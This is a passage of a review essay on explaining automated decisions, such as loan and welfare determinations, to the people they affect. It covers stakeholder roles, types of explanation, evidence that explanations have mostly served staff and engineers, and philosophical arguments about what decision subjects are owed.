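# Explaining automated decisions to the people they affect: what vulnerable groups need

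## Who decides, who is decided about, and what an explanation is

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or gives a human decision-maker a score or recommendation. Banks use such systems to judge loan applications, and public authorities use them to grant, cut or reclaim benefits. Many rely on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases that go with particular outcomes. The resulting model can be too complicated for even its builders to follow. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make the output of such models understandable to people. It matters who an explanation is for, because people dealing with the same decision can want very different things from it.

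*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical bank that combines a machine-learning model with its own business rules and refuses a loan to an applicant, Bob. Bob wants to know why, and what he could change to be approved next time. The loan officer wants to know whether the model's recommendations are sound enough to act on, and it might help her to see how the bank treated earlier applicants with similar profiles. The engineer wants to find out where the model is confident and where it is unsure, in order to improve it. A regulator checks whether the system as a whole complies with the law. The bank's executives may not care much about Bob's case, as long as the model's recommendations are reasonable in most cases.

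Oddly, this Bob never asks whether the bank treated him fairly. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) puts that question first on the applicant's list, ahead of what he could change. It adds that an engineer can use a detailed account of the model's inner workings, but an applicant needs the reasons in simple words, without formulas or banking jargon. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of the field, lists similar groups and says the people affected want either to get a better result or to contest the one they got.

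Regulators ask more questions than the loan example suggests. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), says that financial supervisors want to know whether a model's outputs are appropriate, whether the firm follows the rules on using models, and whether discrimination is going unnoticed. The definition of "explainability" also depends on who is asking. The paper quotes American banking agencies, for whom it means "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", whereas for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it means that the people affected can understand how the outcome came about. A bank could meet the American definition with a technical file that would be useless to Bob.

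### The people around a decision

Bob is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The decision-maker is the organisation that decides and the staff who use the system on its behalf, in this case the bank and its loan officer.

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes more roles. In its version of the loan case, the creators build the system, and the operators are the customer-facing staff who enter Bob's details and read the result. The executors are more senior employees who have already decided what the bank does with a given result. Examiners, such as a financial ombudsman, may investigate afterwards. The paper uses "data-subjects" for earlier applicants whose records were used to train the model. European data protection law uses the same term for anyone whose personal data an organisation holds, so in that sense Bob is one too. The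 division between operators and executors matters in practice because the employee who gives Bob the bad news may have no power to change the decision and may not know the reasons for it.

Bob also cannot count on the staff to take his side. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, describe human decision-makers as buffers between an AI system and more vulnerable people, but their duty to act in those people's interest varies. It is strong for a doctor treating a patient and much weaker for someone processing loan or housing applications. The decision-maker's interests may even conflict with the applicant's. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear applicants will game a system they understand too well. Mansi and colleagues argue that companies have good reason to make explanations useful to their own staff, but little reason to give applicants information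 that would help them and harm the company.

An intermediary is someone who helps a decision subject deal with the decision-maker. *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* (Mansi and Riedl, 2024) notes that researchers use the word for anyone who joins others in pushing back against a wrong or unjust decision, including lawyers and charities. *Understanding contestability on the margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) uses the idea of "accompaniment", borrowed from global health, for this kind of work, which is open-ended and goes well beyond passing on information. Intermediaries need not be legal professionals, and *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for social counsellors who have to understand and contest the output of a system for detecting welfare fraud.

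Intermediaries have their own questions. A debt adviser who helps Bob will want the facts of his file, but a lawyer building a case may also need to know how the model treats other people like him. The lawyer may be unable to inspect the model, or to understand the raw data even if the bank hands it over. In *Why explainable AI needs such a thing as Society* (2022), Judith Faßbender of HIIG, a German internet research institute, proposes a further audience, the "public advocate", which is an organisation that speaks for the general public or for a particular group. Such an organisation needs to know how the system works in general as well as what it does in single cases, because a pattern that harms many people slightly may be invisible to each of them.

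### Why "user" and "stakeholder" are poor words for this

Much writing on explainable AI refers to "users". The term is clear enough when the person who uses the software is also the one affected by it. Tomsett and colleagues give the example of a phone app for planning a drive, where one person enters the destination, picks a route and has to live with the choice. In the loan case, different people have these roles. The officer uses the system, while Bob is only affected by it and may never see a screen or learn that a model was involved. Yet Hind and colleagues use the word for both groups, calling loan officers "end user decision makers" and applicants "affected users". If researchers then report that an explanation helped users, a reader has to search the methods section to find out which group they mean.

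The European Union's lawmakers ran into this problem when they drafted the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In the European Commission's 2021 proposal, the "user" was the organisation under whose authority a system runs, here the bank. The proposal had no word for people like Bob. Ada Lovelace Institute's *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI* (2022) recommended renaming these organisations "deployers" and adding the term "affected persons" for people such as job applicants whose CVs an AI system processes and students whose final grades it determines. Yesiltuna (2026) traces the term "deployer" to the European Parliament's amendments. One parliamentary committee wanted to separate the roles because doctors and patients do quite different things with the same application. Under the current wording, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, an "affected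 person" may ask for an explanation and the "deployer" has to provide it.

"Stakeholder" fails in a different way, because it is too broad. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) recounts that Freeman introduced the word to the study of organisations in 1984, and that in its broad sense it covers anyone who can affect a firm's purpose or be affected by it. The engineer, the regulator, the bank's shareholders and Bob all qualify. The paper also reports the criticism that this breadth can lead designers to neglect people on the margins. For example, a team can truthfully say that it consulted stakeholders even if it talked to nobody outside the bank.

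### Kinds of explanation

Explanations differ in scope. What researchers call a "global" explanation describes how the whole system behaves in general, including what information it takes in, what it gives weight to, and perhaps how often it is wrong. A "local" explanation covers a single decision, such as the decision to refuse Bob. The regulator mostly needs a global explanation and Bob mostly needs a local one, although a person who suspects discrimination will probably want both.

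They also differ in form. The main forms, in terms of Bob's loan, are these:

- A factor ranking lists the inputs that weighed most in a decision. Bob's might put his existing debts at the top, followed by his short time in his present job. Researchers call this "feature attribution", and software produces it by estimating how much each input influenced the result. The ranking does not tell Bob how much less debt would have been enough.
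- A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a loan that the bank would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. A program typically searches for a small change that tips the result. There are usually several such changes, so somebody has to choose which ones Bob hears about.
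- An explanation by example shows similar people and what happened to them. This is what Arya and colleagues suggest for the loan officer.
- A model simple enough to read directly needs no separate explanation. A small decision tree, which is a short series of questions with branching answers, would let Bob follow his own answers down to the refusal.

Except for the directly readable model, these explanations usually come from an extra procedure applied to a finished model, which is why researchers call them "post hoc". An explanation is faithful if it matches how the decision-maker reached the decision, and a post hoc explanation may not. For example, a sentence about Bob's income may be clear, polite and easy to act on but still unfaithful because his income barely affected the model's output, and Bob can't tell that from the sentence.

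If the loan officer has the last word, even a perfectly faithful account of the model explains only part of the decision, because Bob would also need to know what she thought of its recommendation. The data behind a decision can also matter more to him than the reasoning. Faßbender lists the input data, the model and the decision as separate things one can explain. For somebody whose file contains a mistake, a plain list of what the bank believed about them may be more useful than any ranking.

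The vocabulary varies across disciplines. Arya and colleagues treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as more or less the same. Mansi and Riedl point out that the legal scholars Babic and Cohen keep "interpretable" for models that are understandable by design, while the computer scientists Abdul and colleagues use "interpretable machine learning" for explanations produced after the fact, which is nearly the reverse.

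### Recourse, contestation and justification

People also want explanations for different purposes, and an explanation that serves one purpose well may be useless for another. Huang and Grote distinguish three such purposes.

Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. For example, Bob might pay off his credit card and apply again. Contestation means demanding that the decision-maker correct a decision, or the way it decides, because it is wrong. Bob might show that the largest debt in his file belongs to another man with the same name and insist that the bank reconsider his application. Justification means giving reasons why it is right to use the system or to decide in this way, rather than describing how the system works. The bank might give Bob grounds for believing that its model predicts missed repayments reliably and treats different groups of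 applicants fairly.

Someone who seeks recourse assumes that the refusal was justified and the advice is honest, and looks ahead. Someone who contests a decision suspects that something went wrong and looks back for the error, which an opponent may prefer to keep hidden. According to Huang and Grote, the applicant has to find the mistake when contesting a decision, but developers and decision-makers have to show that a model is reliable, since ordinary applicants cannot be expected to run the statistics. On their account, the applicant does not have to prove the whole case, but needs enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review.

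Suppose the bank would have lent to Bob if he had been ten years younger. This counterfactual is useless for recourse because he can't change his age, but it might be exactly what he needs for a complaint. Even a well-meaning bank would leave it out if it told Bob only about changes he could make.

Researchers disagree about how far contestation should reach. Huang and Grote restrict it to single decisions and, for simplicity, to fully automated ones. They contrast this with the definition by Alfrink and colleagues, which also includes protection against illegitimate or unaccountable decision-making. The narrow definition makes it easier to work out what information an applicant needs. But it is poorly suited to someone who accepts that the bank applied its rules correctly to him and objects to the rules themselves, so the wider definition is more useful for people who depend on a public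 service.

Hind and colleagues ask that an explanation justify a decision in a way "that increases trust in the decision". Increasing trust is a weaker requirement than giving good reasons, since a friendly letter could raise Bob's trust without offering any good reason for the refusal. Which of the three purposes a decision-maker is morally bound to serve is a separate question.

### What makes people vulnerable

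A vulnerable group consists of people whose poverty, disability, language, legal status or dependence on a service makes a decision harder to avoid, understand or challenge.

People can avoid a decision only if they have an alternative. Bob can try another bank, but somebody who claims housing support has only one authority to apply to. *Recital 58* of the AI Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes people who apply for or receive essential public benefits as "typically dependent" on them and in a vulnerable position towards the authorities. According to the recital, credit scores also determine access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications. So Bob may have less freedom to go elsewhere than it seems, if the next bank and his next landlord consult the same score.

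People may fail to understand an explanation for reasons unrelated to the model. They may read poorly, or read well but not in the language of the letter. A blind applicant may receive the explanation as a chart. Someone with a cognitive disability may understand each sentence of a notice but by the second page have lost track of what they need to do.

Challenging a decision takes time and often money, and a person whose payments have just stopped is short of money. Migrants with insecure legal status face an added risk and may reasonably hesitate to challenge any branch of the state. Fear of retaliation also deters people when the caseworker who would receive their complaint decides on next month's payment. Mansi and colleagues list poverty, feelings of obligation and fear among the reasons people may accept an AI system's decision when they should not. An applicant's silence is therefore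 poor evidence that they found the refusal fair or even understood it.

Vulnerability depends on a person's circumstances and is not a fixed trait. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, one criterion for adding systems to the high-risk list is whether people are in a vulnerable position "in relation to the deployer", which can result from status, authority, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, or age. *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an article on Oxford University Press's blog, interprets this to mean that vulnerability comes in degrees and belongs to a relationship between two parties. It contrasts this wording with the Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, which names only age, disability and "a specific social or economic situation". On a plain reading, that leaves out employees, people with addictions and victims of gender-based violence. The need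 for precision in a ban is a reason for the shorter list, but the omissions show how easily a list of groups misses people.

The same person can be in a strong position with one institution and a weak one with another. If a bank turns down a well-paid engineer on a work visa, she can apply to another bank, with a lawyer's help if she likes. She has no alternative to the immigration office, her job and home depend on its decision, and she may hesitate to complain about anything. A citizen has no such worry about immigration officials, but if he loses his job and has to claim benefits, he will depend on the welfare office in the same way.

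## Reviews and workplace interviews: whom explanations have served

Critics of explainable AI say that it has served the engineers who build automated decision systems and the organisations that run them, and has neglected the people affected by the decisions. The evidence comes from interviews with people who work with such systems and from reviews of who took part in published studies. The interviews support this criticism fairly well, but the reviews support a slightly different one, that most researchers who propose a way of explaining decisions have not tested it on anyone, including engineers.

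### Who gets explanations at work

Much later work starts from the interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), which covered roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells explanation tools, interviewed around twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use such tools. The other thirty or so interviewees worked for about twenty companies, universities and non-profits, most of which belonged to the Partnership on AI, which promotes good practice in the field. About half of these thirty were researchers or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors who had advised companies.

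The paper lists eight systems in use. In five of them, the explanations went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to find faults in a model and to check that it had learned something sensible before it went live. In the other three, they went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and in none did they go to the person judged. The organisations also compared explanation methods only by mathematical properties, such as how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and not by whether readers understood the explanations.

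Some organisations wanted to go further but did not succeed. An insurer hoped to show drivers how it priced people similar to them, using a technique that finds the past cases with the most influence on a prediction. The computation took too long, and many of the cases it found were outliers so unusual that they influenced every customer's result. A firm that explains credit models for lenders could produce statements like "55% of the decision was decided by your age", but applicants did not see them.

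Interviewees gave other reasons for keeping explanations inside their organisations. The explanations sometimes reflected accidental patterns in the data that a loan officer would find odd. Counterfactual explanations could describe changes that nobody could make. Three organisations raised privacy concerns, because outsiders can sometimes work out details of the model or its training data from the explanations.

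The study has weaknesses as evidence about decision subjects. Bhatt and colleagues define an "end user" as someone who receives a model's output or makes a decision based on it, such as a loan officer, but elsewhere they use the term for people whom the decision affects. The list of eight systems is therefore more informative than the general statement that end users rarely get explanations. The sample also came from a seller of explanation tools and a network with a declared interest in responsible AI, so the organisations sampled were probably more interested in explanation than most.

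Later interviews suggest that even engineers may use these methods less than the early study implied. *Explainable AI in Practice* (Okolo and Lin, 2024) reports interviews held in 2023 with twelve people who built AI for social purposes in countries such as Uganda, India and Togo. Ten of them were academics. All twelve thought explanation methods would help them in their work, but only three used them. Some doubted that the methods would help the users of their systems. Two of these sceptics had policymakers and bankers in mind, so an assumption that people won't understand can keep explanations even from professionals.

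Some of the twelve distinguished "direct" users from "indirect" ones. In a humanitarian aid project, the direct users are the officials who use the system to decide which citizens get money first, and the indirect users are those citizens. Developers dealt with the officials throughout a project but seldom involved the citizens, although several said they should. One developer wanted stakeholders to have a general sense of how the algorithm worked and to "feel comfortable with it", but did not expect them to understand individual eligibility decisions, even though those are the decisions that matter to a family the system has passed over.

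The most recent interviews come from journalism. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed fifteen engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and *Der Spiegel*, about the software that picks articles for readers. No organisation reported using explainability algorithms, although one interviewee thought the engineers "probably use everything". Several engineers looked for faults by hand, for instance by checking the results for a few readers. Three organisations had dashboards that helped editors see what the software was recommending. Explanations for readers were rare and generic.

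A reader who gets the wrong article loses very little, so we can't infer from this how a bank or a welfare office behaves. But here too, the available explanations reached staff before the public.

### Who takes part in the studies

Reviewers of the literature have mostly asked whether researchers checked that their explanations work. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainability (0.7%) included any evaluation with people. It also cites Nauta and colleagues' survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five papers tested an explanation with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

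The 0.7% is probably too low. *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025), a paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, analysed 607 explainability papers with user studies, far more than 128. By either estimate, researchers still left most methods untested.

Pičulin and colleagues also criticized the user studies. Most lacked a comparison with a baseline, or with a placebo, meaning a text that looks like an explanation but contains no information. Without a placebo, a researcher can't tell whether participants responded to the content or to getting any explanation at all. The participants and settings also bore little resemblance to real ones. For example, someone who plays a refused loan applicant online for a few minutes doesn't face the consequences of being refused a loan.

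Engineers are not the usual test subjects either. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 user studies in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* and sorted participants into people who design AI, people who use it for analysis or decisions at work, and novices. They found no studies of people who design AI. They do say that popular methods suit developers best, and give the example of LIME, a widely used program that ranks factors, whose output contains technical terms and mathematical expressions. It is therefore fair to say that researchers built many of these methods for engineers.

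Peters and Carman's *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* gives the most detailed count of where participants came from. It covers 206 user studies from 2012 to mid-2022. In 99 of them (48.1%), the researchers gave no information about participants' cultural background, for which Peters and Carman used country or region as a stand-in. Of the other 107 studies, 87 (81.3%) sampled only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and nine sampled only people from elsewhere.

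Peters and Carman found that in 75 of the 107 studies that reported cultural background (70.1%), the researchers generalised beyond the population they had studied, typically by writing that "users" or "people" prefer something. Of those 75, 63 had only Western participants. Studies with sweeping conclusions did not have noticeably more diverse samples than studies with cautious ones.

A single sweeping sentence was enough for a paper to count, so the 70.1% will include some papers that were otherwise careful. Country is also only a rough guide to the kind of vulnerability at issue here. An American sample could consist entirely of benefit claimants, and an Indian one of software engineers. The review shows that samples were culturally narrow, but it does not establish that they left out the poor.

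Culture could matter because people in different cultures explain behaviour differently. In the psychological studies that Peters and Carman cite, Americans tended to explain a person's actions by character or beliefs, while people in India, Korea and China more often pointed to roles, norms and circumstances, such as economic hardship in the case of a bank robbery. Almost all of the 206 studies tested explanations that cite factors inside the model, and only seven considered things like social rules or context. None tested whether people in, say, Korea would want a different explanation of an AI decision, so that is still a guess. Of 34 earlier literature reviews that Peters and Carman checked, 32 did not comment on the narrow sampling.

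Okolo, Dell and Vashistha (2022), in *Making AI Explainable in the Global South*, looked for work on explainable AI in Africa, Asia, Latin America and other poorer regions and found 16 papers, all from 2019 to 2021. Only three involved the people the system was for, and only one team had tried to deploy its system with them. One of the three, on forecasting clothing sales, involved designers and buyers at an Indian fashion house, who are not a vulnerable group. Another studied community health workers in rural India. A paper on loan outcomes at Kiva, a website that crowdfunds loans for entrepreneurs in developing countries, was not among the three.

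Okolo and colleagues compared the 16 papers in their review with roughly 18,000 explainability papers from the same years. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the 18,000 is a raw Google Scholar count, whereas the 16 were carefully filtered from 208 search results. The researchers also searched only in English. Still, no plausible correction would make three papers a substantial body of research.

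Research in rich countries also leaves out other groups. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022), a review of user studies, found none that targeted people with low literacy. *The Perceptual Gap* (2026) examines how far explainability research has served users with disabilities, and describes a problem that sighted and hearing researchers may overlook. A blind person who relies on an app to describe a scene can't check the description by looking. A welfare claimant who has never seen her file has much the same problem checking a decision about her.

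In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with more than forty authors, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the broadest charge, that the field set out to help end users but ended up mainly helping developers debug their models. Under the heading "XAI Fails Those Who Need It Most", they cite studies in which explanations did not work for children, less-educated people and people with low digital literacy. They also cite evidence that explanations can match the model less accurately for some groups than for others, such as groups defined by race or gender, and can hide a bias that is plain in the decisions. If so, people in such groups may get explanations that are both harder to understand and less faithful to the model.

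The paper only reviews other people's findings. Afroogh and colleagues also weaken their claim about developers by adding that existing methods serve none of these groups well, including developers. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, offers some support for this. It describes a test of three popular explanation methods with professional fraud analysts, in which none improved the analysts' decisions.

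Their proposed remedy is harder to accept from a decision subject's point of view. They would replace explanations of complex systems for end users with testing and certification by experts, much as patients take paracetamol safely although scientists don't fully understand how it works. Bob, the refused loan applicant, could learn from certification that the bank's model is usually right, but not that the bank has mixed up his debts with another man's. Afroogh and colleagues also judge explanations mainly by whether they produce well-placed trust, but someone wrongly refused by a system may need evidence for a complaint more than a reason to trust the system.

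### Why decision subjects get left out

Researchers and practitioners have suggested several causes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Funding may help explain whom explanations have served. According to Afroogh and colleagues, explainable AI became a formal research field through a 2016 programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Mangold and colleagues quote a definition in which the programme aimed to let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their AI partners. That describes someone like the loan officer rather than Bob, who doesn't manage anything. However, the European Union adopted its data protection law in the same year, which gave companies a legal reason to think about the people whose data they process. On a smaller scale, one developer in Okolo and Lin's interviews chose projects after funding organisations approached him with specific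 instructions. This evidence is circumstantial. Showing that money shaped the field would require comparing projects with different kinds of funders.

The evidence is better for ease of recruitment. In 60 of the 206 studies that Peters and Carman reviewed (29.1%), researchers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. According to research that Peters and Carman cite, about 80% of these workers are in the United States. *Towards Better User Requirements* (2022) objects that such workers do not represent any particular field, need or situation. Peters and Carman recommend other websites with more varied participants, but note that researchers may need conventional recruitment to reach people without a computer.

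Finding the right participants takes effort even when they are professionals. In the test with fraud analysts, the researchers had to fit their study around the analysts' daily work. Okolo and Lin's interviewees reported difficulties in involving the citizens affected by their systems, and one mentioned low levels of education and digital literacy. These difficulties don't excuse leaving poor people out, but they help explain it without assuming that anyone wanted to exclude them.

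Ease of measurement is probably another reason researchers often evaluate explanations without users. A researcher can compute how closely a factor ranking matches a model as soon as the program runs, without recruiting anyone, but finding out whether a claimant can use the ranking to spot an error takes months. Srinivas, in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, describes a survey that used a language model to sort explainability papers from the three main machine-learning conferences. Most of the accepted papers proposed new methods, and very few dealt with applications or evaluation. Together with the mathematical criteria in Bhatt and colleagues' list and Pičulin and colleagues' complaint about overreliance on evaluation without users, this is good evidence that researchers habitually develop methods without testing them on users. It is reasonable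 to infer that they do so because it is convenient, though these sources don't establish that.

Direct evidence for secrecy as a motive is limited. Mansi and colleagues write that developers and organisations sometimes use a system's opacity to evade liability, which leaves the people subject to its decisions without a remedy. The closest evidence in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews is that three organisations worried about what explanations might reveal. But interviews are a poor way to detect this motive, because a company that withheld its reasons from applicants to avoid lawsuits would be unlikely to tell a researcher.

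Interviewees in the news study spoke most openly about one cause, the burden of being challenged. One product manager explained the reluctance to tell readers about rankings as "don't poke the bear", meaning that there was no point in inviting complaints from people who had not complained so far. A data scientist said that every news site had tried giving readers full control over their recommendations and had dropped it because it made it harder to push stories the site considered important. The data scientist thought the same applied to explanations. Another employee doubted that readers cared, since only one person, a student, had got in touch in the first year.

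If a news site worries about complaints over article rankings, a lender or welfare office has more to fear, because its mistakes can lead to lawsuits and repayments. This is an argument by analogy, though, and complaints can also give organisations a reason to explain their decisions. One company in Bhatt and colleagues' study wanted explanations so that it could answer customers who complained, and another wanted to give customers the reasons for its underwriting decisions.

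### Where decision subjects have had attention

Legal scholarship has not neglected the people affected by automated decisions. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (*Columbia Law Review*), Strandburg (2019) observed that the debate about explaining such decisions "has focused on explanations to decision subjects". She argued that explanation matters just as much for the people who design a decision system, because an opaque model makes it harder for data scientists to work with subject experts and for anyone to judge whether the criteria will suit unusual cases. People with unusual circumstances also have an interest in that judgment, even if they never see an explanation themselves.

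More recent legal work still often starts from the individual. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring as its example and argues against giving consumers technical explanations, but insists that they should get a rationale for the decision. Both sides of this dispute assume that applicants are owed something, and disagree about what applicants need.

Computer scientists have also considered decision subjects, in a large technical literature on recourse. Its standard example is advice to a refused loan applicant like Bob. But they have seldom tested their advice with people whom a bank or public authority had actually refused. According to *Information That Matters* (2024), explainability research had still not explored the needs of decision subjects in depth.

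Newer work shows a similar pattern. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) starts from the premise that loan applicants, job applicants and students are lay people, for whom the dominant explanation methods remain too technical. The study had five language models write plain-language explanations for people with unfavourable results in four datasets on credit, employment and education, then looked for differences in how the explanations treated different groups. This is a useful check on the texts, and a dataset can supply the cases for it, but it doesn't test whether the people in those cases could have used the explanations.

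Practical advice has also existed for some time. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) reports a discussion in which participants warned that some communities are better able than others to use explanations. One suggested using simpler models whose explanations people can act on. The paper adds that rental applicants, for example, usually have a fair idea of which facts about them should count, so an explanation that names the facts used would help them object. In Britain, Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), an Alan Turing Institute guide for the public sector, had already told project teams to consider how a system might affect the wellbeing of the people and communities concerned, and to make its decisions transparent and interpretable. The guide appeared the year before Bhatt and colleagues published their list of eight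 systems, none of which gave an explanation to the person judged.

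## Moral arguments about what decision subjects are owed

If the bank has no duty to explain its decision to Bob, then the lack of research on applicants like him is only a gap in the literature. Philosophers who think the bank has this duty disagree about its source. The source affects what an explanation must contain and whether the duty extends to people who could not act on one. For example, a claimant with no savings, no adviser and no other office to apply to may learn exactly why her payments stopped and be no better off.

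### Planning under rules and correcting mistakes

Much of the debate responds to *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022). Vredenburgh starts with Josef K., who is arrested and eventually executed in Kafka's *The Trial* without being told the charge. She compares him with schoolteachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs after a secret, complicated model rated their performance, and who could find nobody able to tell them why.

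She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. People have such a right only if it protects something important that is under threat, if nothing else would protect it as well, and if nobody could reasonably object to the cost. Her argument has five steps:

1. People have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. It consists of being able to influence the rules they live under, to plan their lives around those rules, and to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected.
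2. This interest is especially weighty in institutions that have authority over people and that people can't realistically avoid. Such institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can advocate for themselves within them. For example, a state may punish someone only if that person had a chance to obey the law.
3. Opaque decisions threaten this interest, whether the opacity comes from an algorithm or from an old-fashioned bureaucracy.
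4. People need explanations to protect the interest, because other information, such as a test score, is not enough.
5. Decision-makers can provide suitable explanations at a tolerable cost.

The second step probably covers Bob's bank, since Vredenburgh includes private institutions that distribute goods people can hardly do without. She leaves open how many employers it covers.

Vredenburgh defends the fourth step with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Knowing the score may have been enough for Behm, but Vredenburgh replies that most people in his position don't have a lawyer for a father.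 They would not see that the score was grounds for complaint unless they knew why employers thought the test relevant. That seems right, but the case supports giving people lawyers at least as strongly as it supports giving them explanations.

The fifth step is difficult because a simple explanation may be too inaccurate to use, an accurate one may be too complicated to follow, and tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that organisations describe their rules in general terms and that experts, modelled on welfare caseworkers, give people free help in applying them. When Indiana tried out automated welfare applications, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker they could ring to ask which form or signature was missing.

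### What self-advocacy requires

To plan, Bob needs to know the bank's rules and what generally causes people to repay or default on loans. A counterfactual explanation can't replace this knowledge, because the model may base its decision on something that is only correlated with repayment. Bob could then follow the counterfactual advice and be no better able to repay. To influence the rules or get a mistake corrected, he needs to know the rules and the main reasons for having them and for applying them to him.

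Vredenburgh thinks people don't usually need the details of how a system handled their own case. Her example is Robodebt, an Australian system that sent debt notices to benefit claimants. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, and so wrongly counted many people with seasonal or irregular work as having earned too much while claiming. Once campaigners had publicised the method, claimants could correct the errors without knowing any more about their own notices.

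Robodebt is a favourable example, though, because the mistake was in the rule and claimants knew their own earnings. If the bank has confused Bob with another man of the same name, its rules may be flawless, and no description of them will reveal the error. Bob has to see the facts the bank used. Vredenburgh allows for more personal explanations where credit greatly affects people's prospects, but her concern with correcting mistakes seems to require letting people see their files in any serious case.

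The argument is hard to apply to people who can't act on what they learn, because all three parts of self-advocacy are actions. Huang and Grote describe two accounts of why recourse is valuable, and both have this problem. For Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, recourse matters because people can plan their lives only if they can count on being able to avoid or reverse bad decisions. For Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, it matters because it gives people real options, so the advice has to be feasible and varied enough to suit different lives. A single parent who already works every hour she can gains no new option from being told to earn $5,000 more. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) raises the prior question of how the outcome on offer came to be worth pursuing. A jobseeker could receive excellent advice on how to qualify for a course that is no use to her.

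People also need more than an explanation to contest a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that her credit history was too short and her debts too high for her income, but may still be unable to challenge the decision. Vredenburgh concedes that an explanation can't overturn a benefit refusal where there is no appeals process. She also lists weak legal protection among the reasons requiring explanations may be too burdensome. Taken literally, this would let an authority avoid having to explain its decisions by refusing to hear appeals, which she surely doesn't intend. It makes more sense to conclude that the authority owes people an explanation, an adviser and an appeal together.

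### Duties that don't depend on what the person can do

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, start from the decision-maker's conduct. They argue that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they judge. Some of these duties are epistemic, meaning they concern knowledge and evidence, and others are practical. Automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate these duties, which counts heavily against using opaque systems.

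On a natural reading, the bank can fail in such a duty before Bob reads its letter. If the loan officer can't tell why his score is low, she can't know whether she is refusing him for a good reason. An explanation based on this duty would have to show that the bank had adequate evidence about Bob and that the evidence was relevant to how it should treat him, and a ranking of factors alone shows neither.

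This ground applies fully to someone who can't act. A judge who decides cases by tossing a coin wrongs even the defendant who never finds out. But this ground gives that person a weaker claim to an explanation, because an inspector could check how well the bank considered Bob's case without Bob hearing anything about it.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022), the political philosopher Seth Lazar argues that when the stakes are high, good results are not enough to justify some people governing others. Those in power must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to decide, which he thinks comes from democratic authorisation. Citizens must be able to check both, which Lazar calls the publicity requirement. He imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random, notifies only the people chosen and keeps no record.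 Because none of the constables can prove their appointment, residents have no reason to obey them, and the town has failed to give them any authority.

Lazar argues that the powerful owe explanations to the people whose freedom they restrict, but primarily to the political community as a whole. In an earlier draft, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, he calls his argument complementary to Vredenburgh's, which is about the rights of decision subjects.

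The explanation Lazar requires is mostly about the decision system rather than about Bob, and it doesn't need to describe the model's inner workings in detail. Citizens need to know which rules the system applies, whether programmers altered those rules to make them easier to automate, what data the system used, and whether that data is appropriate evidence for this kind of decision. Lazar also wants to know whether people who differ only in something irrelevant, such as race, get the same result, although he notes that race is hard to isolate because it is connected to so much else in a person's life. Citizens should also be told whether a trivial change in the data, or an engineer's arbitrary choice between two equally accurate models, would have reversed the outcome. Finally, there should be a record of who made each decision and who authorised them to make it.

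Lazar's argument works fairly well for a claimant who is too ill or too frightened to complain, because journalists, charities and other citizens can act on the information instead. But it gives her less, because the authority only has to be able to explain a decision on request, not explain every one. The explanation also only has to be one that a "reasonably competent" citizen could understand, which is a poor standard for someone who reads badly or is new to the language. A migrant without a vote has a further problem, since she lives under the system but may not belong to the community that authorises it. Lazar also recognises a duty towards people whose freedom is at stake, which covers her, but he treats it as secondary.

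### Justifications as well as descriptions

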